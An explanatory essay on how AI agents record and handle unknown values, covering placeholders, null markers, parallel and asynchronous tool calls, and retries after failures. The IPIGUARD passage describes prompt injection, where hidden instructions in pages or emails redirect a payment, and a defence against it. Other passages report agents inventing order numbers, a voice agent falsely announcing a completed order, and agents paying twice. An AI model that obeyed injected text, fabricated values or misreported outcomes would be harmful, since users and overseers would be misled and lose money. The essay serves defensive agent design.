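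Conformal methods produce a set of candidate values instead of a single one. A developer runs the model on examples with known answers, measures how unreliable its scores are, and uses the result to decide how many candidates each new set should hold. The set then contains the right value at least, say, 90% of the time. An agent can fill the field when the set holds one value and leave a placeholder when it holds several.

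The guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. That assumption fails if the shop changes its order system, or if the agent's earlier choices affect which cases it meets next. The 90% is an average over all cases, including those where the agent leaves a gap. If half the sets hold a single value, as many as 20% of the values the agent fills in could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

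### The case for guessing

The penalties for errors and blanks are as hard to estimate as probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate partly for this reason, and ask readers to imagine quantifying the penalties for an autopilot's mistakes and for its handing control back to the driver. But even rough penalties show that different fields need different levels of caution. Suppose a correct entry earns one point and a blank earns none. If a wrong date in a draft loses half a point, the agent should fill it in when it is more than 33% sure. If a wrong payment loses 50 points, the agent should be more than 98% sure. An agent that is 80% sure of each should write the date and hold the payment.

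Guessing also looks better when waiting would waste a lot of time. An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask until morning, so if it stops at the first unclear preference, it loses the night. If it is unsure which of two file formats the user wants, it can pick the likelier one and let the user convert the file later. Asking too often can also make confirmations less useful. In its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) warned that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. They would then approve important actions without checking them.

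In many of these cases the agent can use a labelled assumption instead of an unmarked guess or a gap. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes of a question, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI didn't assign points to these outcomes, but as an illustration, they could be worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points.

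- Below 56% confidence, the agent should leave a blank.
- Between 56% and 91%, it should use the value and label it as an assumption.
- Above 91%, it should state the value plainly.

If the agent can reliably fill a placeholder for a deduction of 0.2 points, the placeholder is worth 0.8, which no labelled assumption can beat under this scoring. If filling it means waking somebody up, which deducts 0.6 points, the labelled assumption is the best choice between 78% and 91%. So labelled assumptions are most useful where nobody is available to fill a gap, as long as the label stays with the value.

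### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec described a similar trade-off. OpenAI told its models to look for missing information in the context, in files or on the web, and to ask the user only if they were still unsure. They should then weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task was too unclear, they should make an attempt and mention what information would improve it. Where possible, they should ask and start preliminary work at the same time.

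OpenAI's examples show when a model should make an assumption and when it should ask. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. If a user asks what a pill is for and the label in the photograph is blurred, the model should ask for the name instead of guessing ibuprofen. In another example, which is closer to an agent's mid-task output, a developer wants code translated into JavaScript and a reply containing only valid code, but doesn't say where the code will run. The model assumes Node.js, a common environment, and records the assumption in a code comment, where the next programmer can find it and other software will ignore it.

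OpenAI was stricter about actions. If a user's goals were unclear, an agent was supposed to minimize the expected harm from irreversible mistakes and prefer steps it could undo. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI still expected agents to fill in details themselves while controlling the effects of their actions.

OpenAI published a reorganised version of the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for models that must use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Honesty, one of its five core values, includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, but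 complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

Advice to developers can lean further towards guessing. OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 includes a sample instruction for agents that should work with little supervision. When uncertain, the agent is to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it afterwards rather than stop. The same guide recommends that a shopping agent ask the user much more readily before using a payment tool than before using a search tool.

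Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that waiting for a person during a long unattended task can waste a lot of time. It encourages Claude to find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or to make choices that are clear and reversible. It also asks for particular caution just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. Both companies want agents to keep going through small uncertainties and slow down before serious ones. An agent can use placeholders while asking questions or recording assumptions, but it could also follow either company's guidance without ever marking a field as unknown.

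### People who see an answer stop saying "I don't know"

A guess in a draft does little harm only if somebody catches it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that people will. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions so that the model's answers were almost always wrong.

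In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without money at stake, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The AI answers filled gaps in people's knowledge, but also replaced right answers that some participants would otherwise have given.

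The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer neither earned nor lost money. This makes λ 1, so a participant should answer only if more than 50% sure. In the fourth experiment, which repeated the rule before every question, paid participants without AI answered 59% of the questions and got 54% of those answers wrong. Paid participants with access to AI answered 92% and got about 83% of those wrong. That works out to an average loss of half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it.

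When paid for accuracy, participants with access to AI consulted it less often and declined 8% of questions, compared with 2% when unpaid. But they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. Whether they had asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, where the AI answer appeared on the screen automatically, participants declined 1% of questions without payment and 7% with payment. Those who saw no AI answer declined 35% and 39%, respectively.

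A support worker reading a draft with a delivery date already in it is in a similar position, and may send the email without asking where the date came from. If so, a wrong value in a draft does more harm than it seems to, and an agent should be more confident before it guesses. The experiments support this only indirectly, because Marcoccia and colleagues used film trivia, small payments and an AI that was nearly always wrong, and they didn't test labelled assumptions or placeholders. People might behave differently with an assistant that is usually right, though they would have even less reason to check the occasional invented date.

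## How should "not yet known" be written down?

An agent that leaves a gap still has to write something there. Its choice of placeholder affects whether the person or program handling the next step can spot the gap, tell what is missing and fill in the right value.

Agents usually write tool calls and forms in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. The table shows six ways to write the missing order number from the refund example.

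| Notation | In the draft | What a later step can do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | `"order": ""` | See that nothing is there, but not whether the agent forgot it |
| Text | `"order": "TBD"` | Understand it, if the reader is a person; a program reads it as ordinary text |
| Null | `"order": null` | Detect the gap automatically, but not learn the reason |
| Typed marker | `"order": {"unknown": "order number"}` | Detect the gap and check that whatever fills it is an order number |
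| Named unknown | `"order": {"unknown": "ORDER_1"}` | Put the same value everywhere that ORDER_1 appears |
| Reference | `"order": {"result_of": "lookup_1"}` | Fetch the value when that lookup returns |

### Blanks, text and nulls

An empty field could mean that the agent forgot it, that the lookup hasn't returned or that there is nothing to enter. If the field is optional, the agent can leave it out, and the tool may then fill in a default. A sample weather program in Anthropic's October 2025 documentation uses Fahrenheit whenever the model leaves out the unit. That does little harm for a temperature, but a refund tool that defaulted to "customer changed their mind" would record a reason that nobody gave.

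"N/A" is ambiguous even to people, because it can mean "not available" or "not applicable". E. F. Codd, who devised the relational model behind most business databases, separated these two meanings in a 1986 article in SIGMOD Record. Information is missing but applicable when a value exists and nobody has entered it, such as a supplier's current price for a part. It is inapplicable when no value exists, such as the name of an unmarried employee's spouse. The delivery date in the refund example is missing but applicable. If the customer had bought a download, the date would be inapplicable, and the assistant should delete the line instead of searching for a date.

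Codd wanted databases to have a separate mark for each case and to treat neither mark as a value. Under his scheme, adding a known amount to a missing one gives a missing total, and comparing a date with a missing date gives "maybe" instead of true or false.

Codd objected to using ordinary text to mark unknown values. If a user enters "???" for a supplier whose city is unknown, a search for suppliers outside London will return that supplier, because "???" is not "London". A search for parcels that didn't arrive on 14 March would likewise return every parcel with "TBD" in the date field. If the database has a special mark for unknown values, it leaves these cases out unless the user asks for possible matches.

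Codd also banned both marks from the field that identifies a record. An order record is still usable without a delivery date, but if a refund record has no order number, nobody can tell which order was refunded.

JSON has only one null, so an agent that writes null has to give the reason somewhere else.

### When two gaps have the same answer

The refund call and the email both need the order number. If the assistant writes null in each, a later step could fill them from different lookups, and the customer would get an email confirming a refund on somebody else's order.

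Imieliński and Lipski, in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (1984), solved this problem for databases by giving each unknown a name. In their example, a timetable lists a databases course on Monday and Thursday and a programming course on Tuesday, all with unknown teachers. Ordinary nulls would leave three unrelated blanks. They instead write x for Monday and Thursday and y for Tuesday, which records that the same person teaches databases on both days. Anyone who finds out who teaches on Monday can then fill in Thursday as well. Similarly, if an assistant writes ORDER_1 in both the call and the email, anyone who learns the value for one can fill in the other.

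Two different names may stand for the same value, since one person could teach both courses. Imieliński and Lipski proved that a program can treat named unknowns like ordinary values and still answer many kinds of query correctly, but this fails once a query can contain "not". For example, a customer might complain twice without giving an order number, and the assistant might record ORDER_1 and ORDER_2. A program that concluded these were not the same order could approve two refunds for one purchase.

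They also described tables in which a row holds only under a stated condition. One table records that nails come from either Smith in London or Brown in New York, but not both. An agent could use the same idea to keep partial knowledge that would be lost with a null. If the customer's messages rule out every refund reason except "late" and "damaged", the placeholder can list those two.

### Results that are still on their way

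A null doesn't show whether anybody is fetching the value. Programming languages have had a notation for pending values since the 1980s. Halstead's *Multilisp* (1985) describes a language in which a program can start a calculation and immediately receive a "future", which stands in for the result. When the calculation finishes, the result replaces the future.

Meanwhile, the program can store the future or pass it to another part of the program, because neither operation needs the value. If the program tries to add the future to something, the language suspends the addition until the number arrives. An assistant can treat the pending order number the same way. It can put the placeholder in the email, rearrange the paragraphs and hand the draft to another agent, but it can't issue the refund until the order number arrives.

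In *Promises* (1988), Liskov and Shrira adapted the idea for programs that call one another over a network. They called a promise "a place holder for a value that will exist in the future". Each promise has a type, so a program can't use a promise of a number as if it were a number. A promise starts blocked and becomes ready when the call ends, after which its contents never change. A program that needs the result "claims" the promise and waits until it is ready.

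A promise can also become ready with an error inside. Liskov and Shrira distinguished "unavailable", for a temporary problem such as a broken connection, from "failure", for a permanent one such as a program that no longer exists. Both come with a short explanation of what went wrong. In the refund example, a lookup that times out would be "unavailable", and a corrupt delivery record would be a "failure". An agent that records this difference can use it to decide whether to retry the same source later or look elsewhere.

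In Liskov and Shrira's system, a program can't send a promise as an argument in a call to another machine and has to claim the value first. The same rule would suit agents. Placeholders can circulate in drafts and plans, but only real values should go to live tools. Multilisp enforces its waiting rule automatically, but an agent's draft is just text, so developers have to build the enforcement themselves.

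### What a placeholder should record

Engineers have a similar problem when they describe unbuilt software. In its recommended practice for writing software requirements, IEEE (1998), a professional body for engineers, accepts that "TBD" ("to be determined") is occasionally necessary but considers any document that contains one incomplete. Each TBD should explain why the answer is unknown, what must be done to remove it, who is responsible and by when. A newer standard replaced this one in 2011, according to IEEE, but the rule transfers easily to agents.

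Together with the older work on databases and programming, it suggests four things that a placeholder should record. The three gaps in the refund example would look like this:

| | Order number | Refund reason | Delivery date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of value | Order number | One of the shop's refund reasons | Date |
| Why it is open | Lookup still running | Worker gave no reason | Delivery record would not open |
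| Source or owner | The lookup | The worker | The courier's website, or the worker |
| What must wait | The refund and the email | The refund, if the shop requires a reason | Only the sentence containing the date |

The last row matters most for getting work done. Without it, a later step might hold up the whole refund because an optional date is missing, or send the refund without an order number. A value that appears in several places also needs a name, and a pending value needs a time limit so that it isn't still marked "lookup still running" long after the lookup has failed.

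A marker with all this information would clutter an email, so the agent can put a short marker such as "[DELIVERY DATE]" in the draft and keep the details in a separate list for the worker and the software.

An agent can label every gap clearly and still leave too many. NASA treats more than ten "to be determined", "to be confirmed" or "to be reviewed" entries in a software requirements document as a warning sign. A developer could set a similar limit for an agent and require it to stop drafting and look for some of the missing values when it exceeds that limit.

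### When a live tool accepts the placeholder

The main danger of a placeholder is that a tool may treat it as real data. If the refund tool accepts any text as a reason, it will issue the refund and record "TBD" in the shop's accounts. An email tool will also send a message that begins "Dear [CUSTOMER NAME]". The tool then reports success, so the agent has little reason to go back and fill the gap.

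Placeholders are harder to spot in fields that accept only numbers or dates. An agent can't write "TBD" there, so it may enter 0 or 1 January 1900 to mean "unknown". A person might guess what the odd date means, but a program calculating the average delivery time will include it.

Developers can reduce this risk by making fields nullable, so the schema accepts either a normal value or null. Making the fields mandatory also helps, because the model then has to write null explicitly when it has no value, whereas it could omit an optional field without anyone noticing. A second field can hold the reason, from a short list such as "not given", "still being fetched", "source unreadable" and "does not apply".

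The draft's schema should accept null for the order number so that the agent can record the gap, but the live refund tool's schema should reject null.

Schema checks catch only mistakes that break the schema. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends strict mode, which holds the model's output to the schema, for models that invent a parameter the tool doesn't have. For models that choose a value outside a permitted list, it suggests a shorter list or examples of valid choices. A format check on order numbers would reject "TBD" but accept an invented number in the right format.

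A nullable field lets a model record that a value is unknown, but the model may still guess. Developers can test the field's effect, for instance by asking a model to extract details from web pages that lack some of them. They should also count the nulls it enters when the page does contain the answer, since a model that can easily write null may stop looking too soon.

Developers can also block irreversible calls while any placeholder is unfilled. Before the refund goes out, the software that runs the tools searches every argument for placeholders. If it finds one, it returns an error such as "order number still open, waiting for lookup 1". Ordinary code can do this, so the check doesn't rely on the model to keep track of missing values. It works best with a structured marker that no real value could resemble. In free text, such as the body of an email, developers need a distinctive pattern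 that the code can search for.

The block protects the work of an agent that already marks its gaps, but it has no effect on fabricated values because they contain no marker to find.

### Letting the tool ask the user

Sometimes the tool can request the missing value itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes how this works in a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The feature was already in the protocol's June 2025 version, published by the Model Context Protocol (2025), and the July 2026 version handles it as follows:

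1. The agent's application calls a tool.
2. The tool's server replies that it needs more input, and sends a question with a schema for the answer.
3. The application shows the user a form.
4. The application repeats the original call with the user's response attached.

The refund tool could use this to ask for a reason before refunding any money. The user can accept and submit the form, decline it, or cancel by closing it without choosing. If the user declines, the agent probably needs another source, and the server might offer an alternative. If the user cancels, the gap stays open for now, and the server might ask again later.

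The Model Context Protocol's software development kit returns the submitted fields only if the user accepts, and it checks them against the schema first. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, uses the same three responses and requires agents to treat any response they don't recognise as a cancellation, so they won't mistake it for consent.

These forms give users only a limited way to say "I don't know". The Model Context Protocol allows text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list, but not null. A user who doesn't know the answer can skip an optional field, but if the field is mandatory, they have to abandon the form or make something up. The refund tool could avoid this by including "not known" in its list of reasons.

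Default answers create another risk. The protocol lets a server suggest a default for any field, and recommends that applications fill it in before the user sees the form. If the refund form opens with "damaged" already selected, a busy worker may click "submit" without reading it. The record will then show a reason that a person approved but nobody supplied. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who saw an AI answer rarely said "I don't know", which suggests that many users would leave the default alone.

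Under the protocol, a server must not request passwords or payment credentials through a form, and instead sends the user to a secure web page. The server keeps the credential and uses it in later calls, so neither the model nor the application receives it. The agent should never replace the placeholder for values like these.

Elicitation works only if the tool can detect that a value is missing. If the model has already filled in "item arrived damaged", the refund tool receives a complete call and doesn't trigger a form. A model that invents values can therefore prevent the user from ever seeing a well-designed form.

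### Markers that only returned data can fill

*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an agent that writes explicit markers into its tool calls and fills them in later. The agent is designed to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email for an agent to read and obey. It plans its tool calls before it reads any outside data, so hidden instructions arrive too late to change most of the plan.

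Many arguments are still unknown when the model plans this early. For each one, the model writes "unknown" in angle brackets, followed by the type of data that belongs there. The plan also records which calls depend on the results of others. A call with markers is pending until the results it depends on come back, and any other call can run as it stands.

The model then uses the returned data to fill in the markers, under instructions to change only the marked arguments, give each new value the right type, and infer nothing the data does not state. If nothing in the data matches, it has to leave the marker alone. In the refund example, the model could replace the marker for the order number once the lookup returned, but it could not change a refund amount the worker had already given.

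An attacker can still exploit a marked argument, because outside data will fill it. If the user wants to pay a bill, a hidden instruction to pay somebody else could supply the wrong account number for the planned payment. An and colleagues prompt the model to answer such an instruction with a separate new call, which the software only simulates. The model then goes back to filling the original marker. This attack is a good reason for a placeholder to name its source, so that a value from an unrelated web page can't fill it.

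An and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging software. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks without the defence and 67.0% with it. Across four kinds of attack, the defence reduced the attackers' average success rate from 13.2% to 0.7%. It also roughly doubled the amount of text the agent processed.

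Those results suggest that an agent can work with explicit markers with little loss in ordinary performance. But An and colleagues measured completed tasks and successful attacks, not how often the model invented an argument, so the instruction not to infer values might have reduced fabrication or made no difference.

An and colleagues also found that their agent completed more tasks when it could search further to fill gaps in its plan. The full system can add calls that only read information, such as opening a document that an earlier result mentions, but not calls that change anything. When they removed its ability to add read-only calls, the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack fell from 69.1% to 51.6%, in a separate run from the main comparison.

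Developers who copy this design also need to block tool calls that contain unfilled markers, because a tool that accepts any text could otherwise receive the marker itself as an argument.

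## What happens when tool calls run in parallel?

An agent can write several tool calls in one turn, which is one uninterrupted stretch of output from the model. Software then runs the calls at the same time and returns the results before the next turn. Suppose looking up an order takes two seconds, searching the customer's messages takes three and opening the delivery record takes four. Running the calls in parallel takes four seconds instead of nine.

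The model writes the arguments for every call in a turn before it sees any of that turn's results. This does no harm if each call needs only information the model already has, such as the customer's name. But suppose a refund call also needs an order number, which a lookup call has to return first. If the model writes both calls in the same turn, it has to either invent the number or use a placeholder. Otherwise, it has to leave the refund for a later turn.

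Some calls depend on another action succeeding, even when the agent already has all the values it needs. For example, an agent may have the order number, but "we have refunded your order" isn't true until the refund succeeds. If it issues the refund and sends the confirmation email in the same turn, it is guessing that the refund will succeed.

Software can prevent that mistake by running the refund first and holding back the email if the refund fails. But running the calls one at a time doesn't fix the order number. Even if the lookup finishes before the refund starts, the refund call still contains whatever number the model wrote before the lookup ran.

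### Holding dependent calls for a later turn

The simplest solution is for the model to issue a call only when it has every argument. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the calls in a turn have no fixed order, and Claude issues dependent calls in separate turns. In the refund example, the assistant would gather information in the first turn, issue the refund in the second and write the email in the third. The developer's software returns all the results of a turn in one message, so the assistant can't start the refund until the error from the delivery record arrives, even though the order number was ready two seconds earlier.

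Claude occasionally puts dependent calls in the same turn anyway. Anthropic tells developers that they don't need to detect this in advance. They can run every call and return the tool's ordinary error message if one fails. In Anthropic's example, a command to read a file that doesn't exist yet fails with "No such file or directory", and Claude repeats the call once the file exists. Anthropic advises against running the calls one at a time to avoid such errors, because this is slower and hides the mistake. It suggests an instruction instead: "Only batch tool calls that are independent of each other."

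This approach works if the premature call fails. A refund call for order "PENDING" would probably fail, and the assistant could then repeat it with the real number. But if an invented number matches another customer's order, the tool returns no error. For tools that move money or contact people, developers could add their own check, such as refusing any refund that arrives in the same turn as an order lookup.

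Anthropic's 2025 prompting guide for Claude 4 models includes a sample prompt for getting the model to run as many tool calls in parallel as it can. The prompt ends with a warning against placeholders in tool calls. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5, one of its models at the time, as "particularly aggressive" in running calls in parallel.

The warning suits this design, where the tool receives exactly what the model writes. It is also consistent with placeholders that a program replaces before sending the call. A developer who adds such a program should still reword the warning to allow references in an agreed format, because otherwise the model has two rules that appear to conflict.

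### How well models recognise dependencies

Holding calls back works only if the model knows which calls need which results. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work this out before acting. They first mapped the dependencies among 50,011 tools, using language models to judge pairs. The map contains 43,087 hard dependencies, where one tool needs a value or a change that another produces, and 104,416 soft ones, where the order may matter in some tasks but not others.

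The agent writes a plan listing the tools it will use, their dependencies and the sequence of the calls. It then issues the calls in layers, so the order lookup would go in the first layer and the refund in the second.

The training rewarded the final result, the format of each step and the quality of the plan. Half of the plan reward depended on how many scheduled calls succeeded after everything they required had succeeded in an earlier turn. A refund issued in the same turn as the lookup it depends on would earn nothing toward this half, even if the agent guessed the right number. The agent received a plan reward only if its final answer also earned a reward, because a plan can be consistent and still leave out a necessary tool.

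When Yue and colleagues removed the plan reward, the agent took fewer turns per task, 3.52 instead of 3.76. But its success rate on ToolBench, a set of tasks that require outside tools, fell from 49.7% to 44.6%. They suggest the agent had begun to issue dependent calls before their inputs were ready. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't count those calls or any arguments the agent invented.

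Parallel calls don't help every model. In the same study, the open model Qwen3-32B completed 41.0% of ToolBench tasks when it called one tool at a time and 31.6% when it could call several at once. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, improved slightly, from 53.0% to 55.5%.

Agents also have trouble finding a dependency error afterwards. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models partly completed plans with errors in them and asked them to diagnose the problem and write a new plan. The benchmark has 10,626 cases and 14 types of error. Every model completed at least 88% of the tasks, but all averaged below 70 out of 100 for the quality of their diagnosis and planning.

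The scores for diagnosis depended on the type of error. These are for the easier cases, in which the error had just occurred:

| Error in the plan | DeepSeek-V4-flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | 82 | 58 |
| Wrong dependency | 73 | 35 |
| Redundant call | 69 | 32 |

A missing argument tends to cause a visible failure, but a redundant call usually succeeds. In one case, an agent planning a vegetable garden got an empty result because it had passed the wrong type of argument. It blamed an earlier step, restarted the whole workflow and took 18 rounds to finish a task that needed 6. Because the tools were simulated, this wasted only time and computing. If the workflow had included a refund, the customer might have received it twice.

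A language model gave most of the scores and matched human raters exactly about 81% of the time. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the newest agents may do better. Guan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on pairs of better and worse responses to the same task. This reduced the share of its plans that software could not run from 10.3% to 5.9% on the easier cases.

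### References that software fills in

An agent can write the refund call before the lookup runs if it uses a reference placeholder for the order number. Software runs the lookup, copies the number from the result into the refund call, and then runs the refund. The model doesn't need another turn to copy the number.

In ReWOO (Xu et al., 2023), the model writes its whole plan before any tool runs, using labels such as #E1 for results that don't exist yet. In LLMCompiler (Kim et al., 2024), the model writes a graph of calls and their dependencies. Software runs the independent calls in parallel and replaces the placeholders in the others with results as they arrive.

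A complete plan written in advance can't respond to surprises. Yue and colleagues compared ReWOO with an agent that took one step at a time. Both used GPT-4.1 and had to choose their tools before starting. ReWOO completed 37.0% of ToolBench tasks and the step-by-step agent 34.1%. On API-Bank, a second benchmark, ReWOO completed 12% and the step-by-step agent 20%, a difference of only four tasks out of 50. When the step-by-step agent could also look for new tools during the task, it completed 53.0% on ToolBench, so being able to change course mattered more than the choice between the two ways of planning.

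Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, describe a current system that applies references to one turn at a time. With their notation, the assistant could write two calls together:

1. Find the customer's latest order.
2. Refund order `$1.order_number`.

The reference means "the order number in the result of call 1". The software collects all the references, works out which calls depend on others and runs the calls in levels. Calls on the same level run in parallel. The software also checks what each tool reads and changes, so that no call reads a record before an earlier call in the same turn has updated it.

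The system rejects references with a clear error unless the model's instructions state that it can use them. This prevents a live tool from receiving `$1.order_number` as if it were an order number. Without training, the small model in the study never used references, even when it could. After training, it completed as many office tasks with references as it did making one call at a time, and it used 41% fewer tool-calling turns and 25% fewer model calls.

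The drawback is that software may act on a result before the model has received it. Suppose the model uses `$1.orders[0].number` to refer to the newest order, which is correct only if the lookup lists the newest order first. If the list starts with the oldest order, the software refunds the wrong one. The number is real and comes from the right source, so neither a format check nor a search for leftover placeholders would stop the call.

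Kovalenko and Redchych reduce this risk by requiring the user's confirmation before any action that can't be undone, including refunds. The agent would look up the order in one turn, propose the refund, and issue it only after the worker agreed. Under this rule, references mainly save turns on searches and on changes that are easy to correct. References in this system are also limited to selecting part of an earlier result, so if the refund were half the price of the order, the model would have to wait for the price and calculate the amount in a later turn.

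### Working while a call runs

With references, the model hands over a group of calls and stops. With asynchronous calls, it starts a slow call and carries on with other work. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes this arrangement for GPT-6 Astra and later models. Applied to the refund, it would work like this:

1. The developer marks the order lookup as asynchronous and gives it an extra argument for a handle, a name by which the model can refer to the call later.
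2. The model calls the lookup with a new handle, such as `order_lookup_1`.
3. The application starts the lookup and records which call and which job the handle belongs to.
4. The model drafts the email and leaves a placeholder for the order number.
5. When the model can't go further without the number, it calls a wait tool with the handle `order_lookup_1`.
6. The application waits for the lookup, returns its result under the original call and then reports that the wait is over.
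7. The model issues the refund with the real number and puts the same number in the email.

The order of the two messages in step 6 matters because the wait tool returns only a status. If the status came first, the model could resume before receiving the number. Each handle must also be unique within the conversation. If the worker asks for a second refund and the model reuses `order_lookup_1`, the application could return the first customer's order.

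The application can deliver results as they become available, and OpenAI recommends the wait tool only when the next step depends on a result that hasn't arrived. Developers have to build the wait tool and the record of handles themselves. They can use asynchronous calls only for tools that their own application runs, and can't combine them with parallel calls in OpenAI's multi-agent mode.

A placeholder could name the handle as its source. For example, the assistant could write "[ORDER NUMBER: order_lookup_1]" in the draft, and the application could replace it when the lookup returned. OpenAI's design doesn't include this step, but the application already keeps the information needed for it. The handle would then work like a promise, except that the model could still write a number of its own instead.

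OpenAI's sample program includes an instruction for the model to use the actual result when it arrives and "never invent it", but an instruction may not be enough. The application tracks which lookups are still running, so it could also reject any refund the model tries to issue before the relevant lookup finishes. This check would catch a fabricated order number, which a search for placeholders would miss.

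The same design lets an agent ask the user a question and keep working. The assistant could ask why the customer wants a refund, then draft the email while the worker types a reply. OpenAI warns developers not to return a message saying that the question is on the screen, because the result of the call should be the worker's answer. Such a message would make the call appear finished, and the model might go ahead without knowing the customer's reason.

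The worker may also close the question or never reply. If an application lets questions expire, OpenAI recommends returning an explicit "no answer" result. The refund reason is then no longer pending, and the assistant can search the customer's messages, ask again or leave the refund undone. Without that result, the assistant might wait forever or treat silence as permission to choose a reason.

### Talking while a call runs

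Voice agents have another reason not to wait, because a caller who hears nothing may think the line has gone dead. In Google's Gemini Live API, a service for spoken conversation, the model keeps talking and listening by default while tool calls run. In an example from Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*, a user asks for a flight to New York and then asks what time it is there. The model tells the user the time while the booking is still in progress.

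Google recommends that the application prompt the model to tell the user about the delay. In the example, the application tells the model to repeat the sentence "I'm booking your ticket now, please wait." This sentence is a spoken placeholder for the outcome. Because the application supplies the wording, the model has no opportunity to announce a success that hasn't happened.

The application can also choose what the model does when the result arrives:

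- It can add the result silently, so the model mentions it only if the user asks.
- It can have the model wait for a pause before announcing the result.
- It can interrupt the conversation, which Google Cloud recommends only for critical alerts.

Google admits that the model sometimes announces a result it should have kept silent about, and suggests that developers who need to prevent this not return the result at all. That would be a poor choice for a refund, because the assistant would never receive the outcome and could only guess if the customer asked whether the refund had gone through.

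According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, an application using the company's voice service first adds a tool call's result to the conversation, labelled with the call's ID, and then sends a second message asking the model to respond. The developer can wait for a suitable moment to send the second message.

An agent that talks while a tool call is running can make two kinds of error. The first is a false report. In *Long function calls and realtime API*, a forum post from mid-2025 or earlier, a developer describes an OpenAI voice agent whose order tool could take 30 seconds. The agent sometimes told users that an order was complete while the call was still running, even after the developer returned an "in progress" status and added instructions to check before answering. This is one person's experience with an older model. The failure matters more in speech than in a draft because nobody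 can correct the sentence before the customer hears it.

The second is a repeated call. Google Cloud warns of a small chance that the model will call the same tool again before the first result arrives. In its example, the model answers the question about the time in New York and books the flight again in the same turn. The application can ignore the second call while the first is pending, but it should also compare the arguments, since a customer may want two tickets.

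Some developers would rather pause the conversation while a tool runs. In *Disabling asynchronous tool calling with gpt-realtime*, tmtcam-042 asked how to make an OpenAI voice model ignore the user until a tool had finished. Another forum member suggested muting the microphone during the tool call. This prevents a misleading answer to a question such as "has it gone through yet?", but leaves the user in silence.

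### What each design costs

A calculation shows when each design saves time. Suppose the model takes two seconds to start a turn, one second to write a tool call and six seconds to write the email. The refund takes two seconds, and the worker has already given a reason. The table shows how long the assistant needs to issue the refund and finish the draft.

| Design | Model turns | Two-second lookup | Ten-second lookup | Main risk |
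|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold dependent calls | 3 | 18 seconds | 26 seconds | The model puts a guessed number in the first turn |
| Write references | 1 | 14 seconds | 22 seconds | Software refunds the wrong order before the model sees the result |
| Call asynchronously | 3 | 17 seconds | 21 seconds | The model acts before the number arrives |

References save the most turns and are fastest when the lookup is quick. Asynchronous calls are fastest with the slower lookup because the model writes the email while it waits. They can't save more time than the independent work takes, so with a lookup of several minutes all three designs would take nearly the same time. If the worker has to confirm the refund first, the reference design needs at least one more turn and loses much of its advantage.

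A voice agent runs its calls the same way as the asynchronous design and takes about as long to complete the refund. It needs extra turns to talk to the customer, and in each one it could announce a result too early or repeat a call.

### When a call may or may not have gone through

So far, the agent has lacked a value it needed before acting, but it may also not know afterward whether the action took place. Suppose the assistant sends the refund request and the connection times out. The shop's payment system may never have received the request, or it may have paid the customer and the reply was lost.

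*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent's payment to Alex went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent first checked its past payments. In the other, it sent the payment again and cost the user an extra $200. The task's scoring didn't detect the duplicate because it checked only that the right people had received payments of the right size.

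The best response depends on something the agent can't see in the error message:

| What the agent does | If the payment failed | If the payment went through |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it again immediately | One payment | Two payments |
| Stops and reports the error | No payment | One payment |
| Checks, then decides | One payment | One payment |

Checking first may not be enough, because the request may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and support tickets. The study covered nine recent models and 25,930 runs, with deliberate faults such as lost replies and delayed requests. A program, rather than a language model, judged each run by comparing it with a complete record of what had taken effect.

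When only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked the records, found no sign of the action and sent the request again, and then the first request arrived too.

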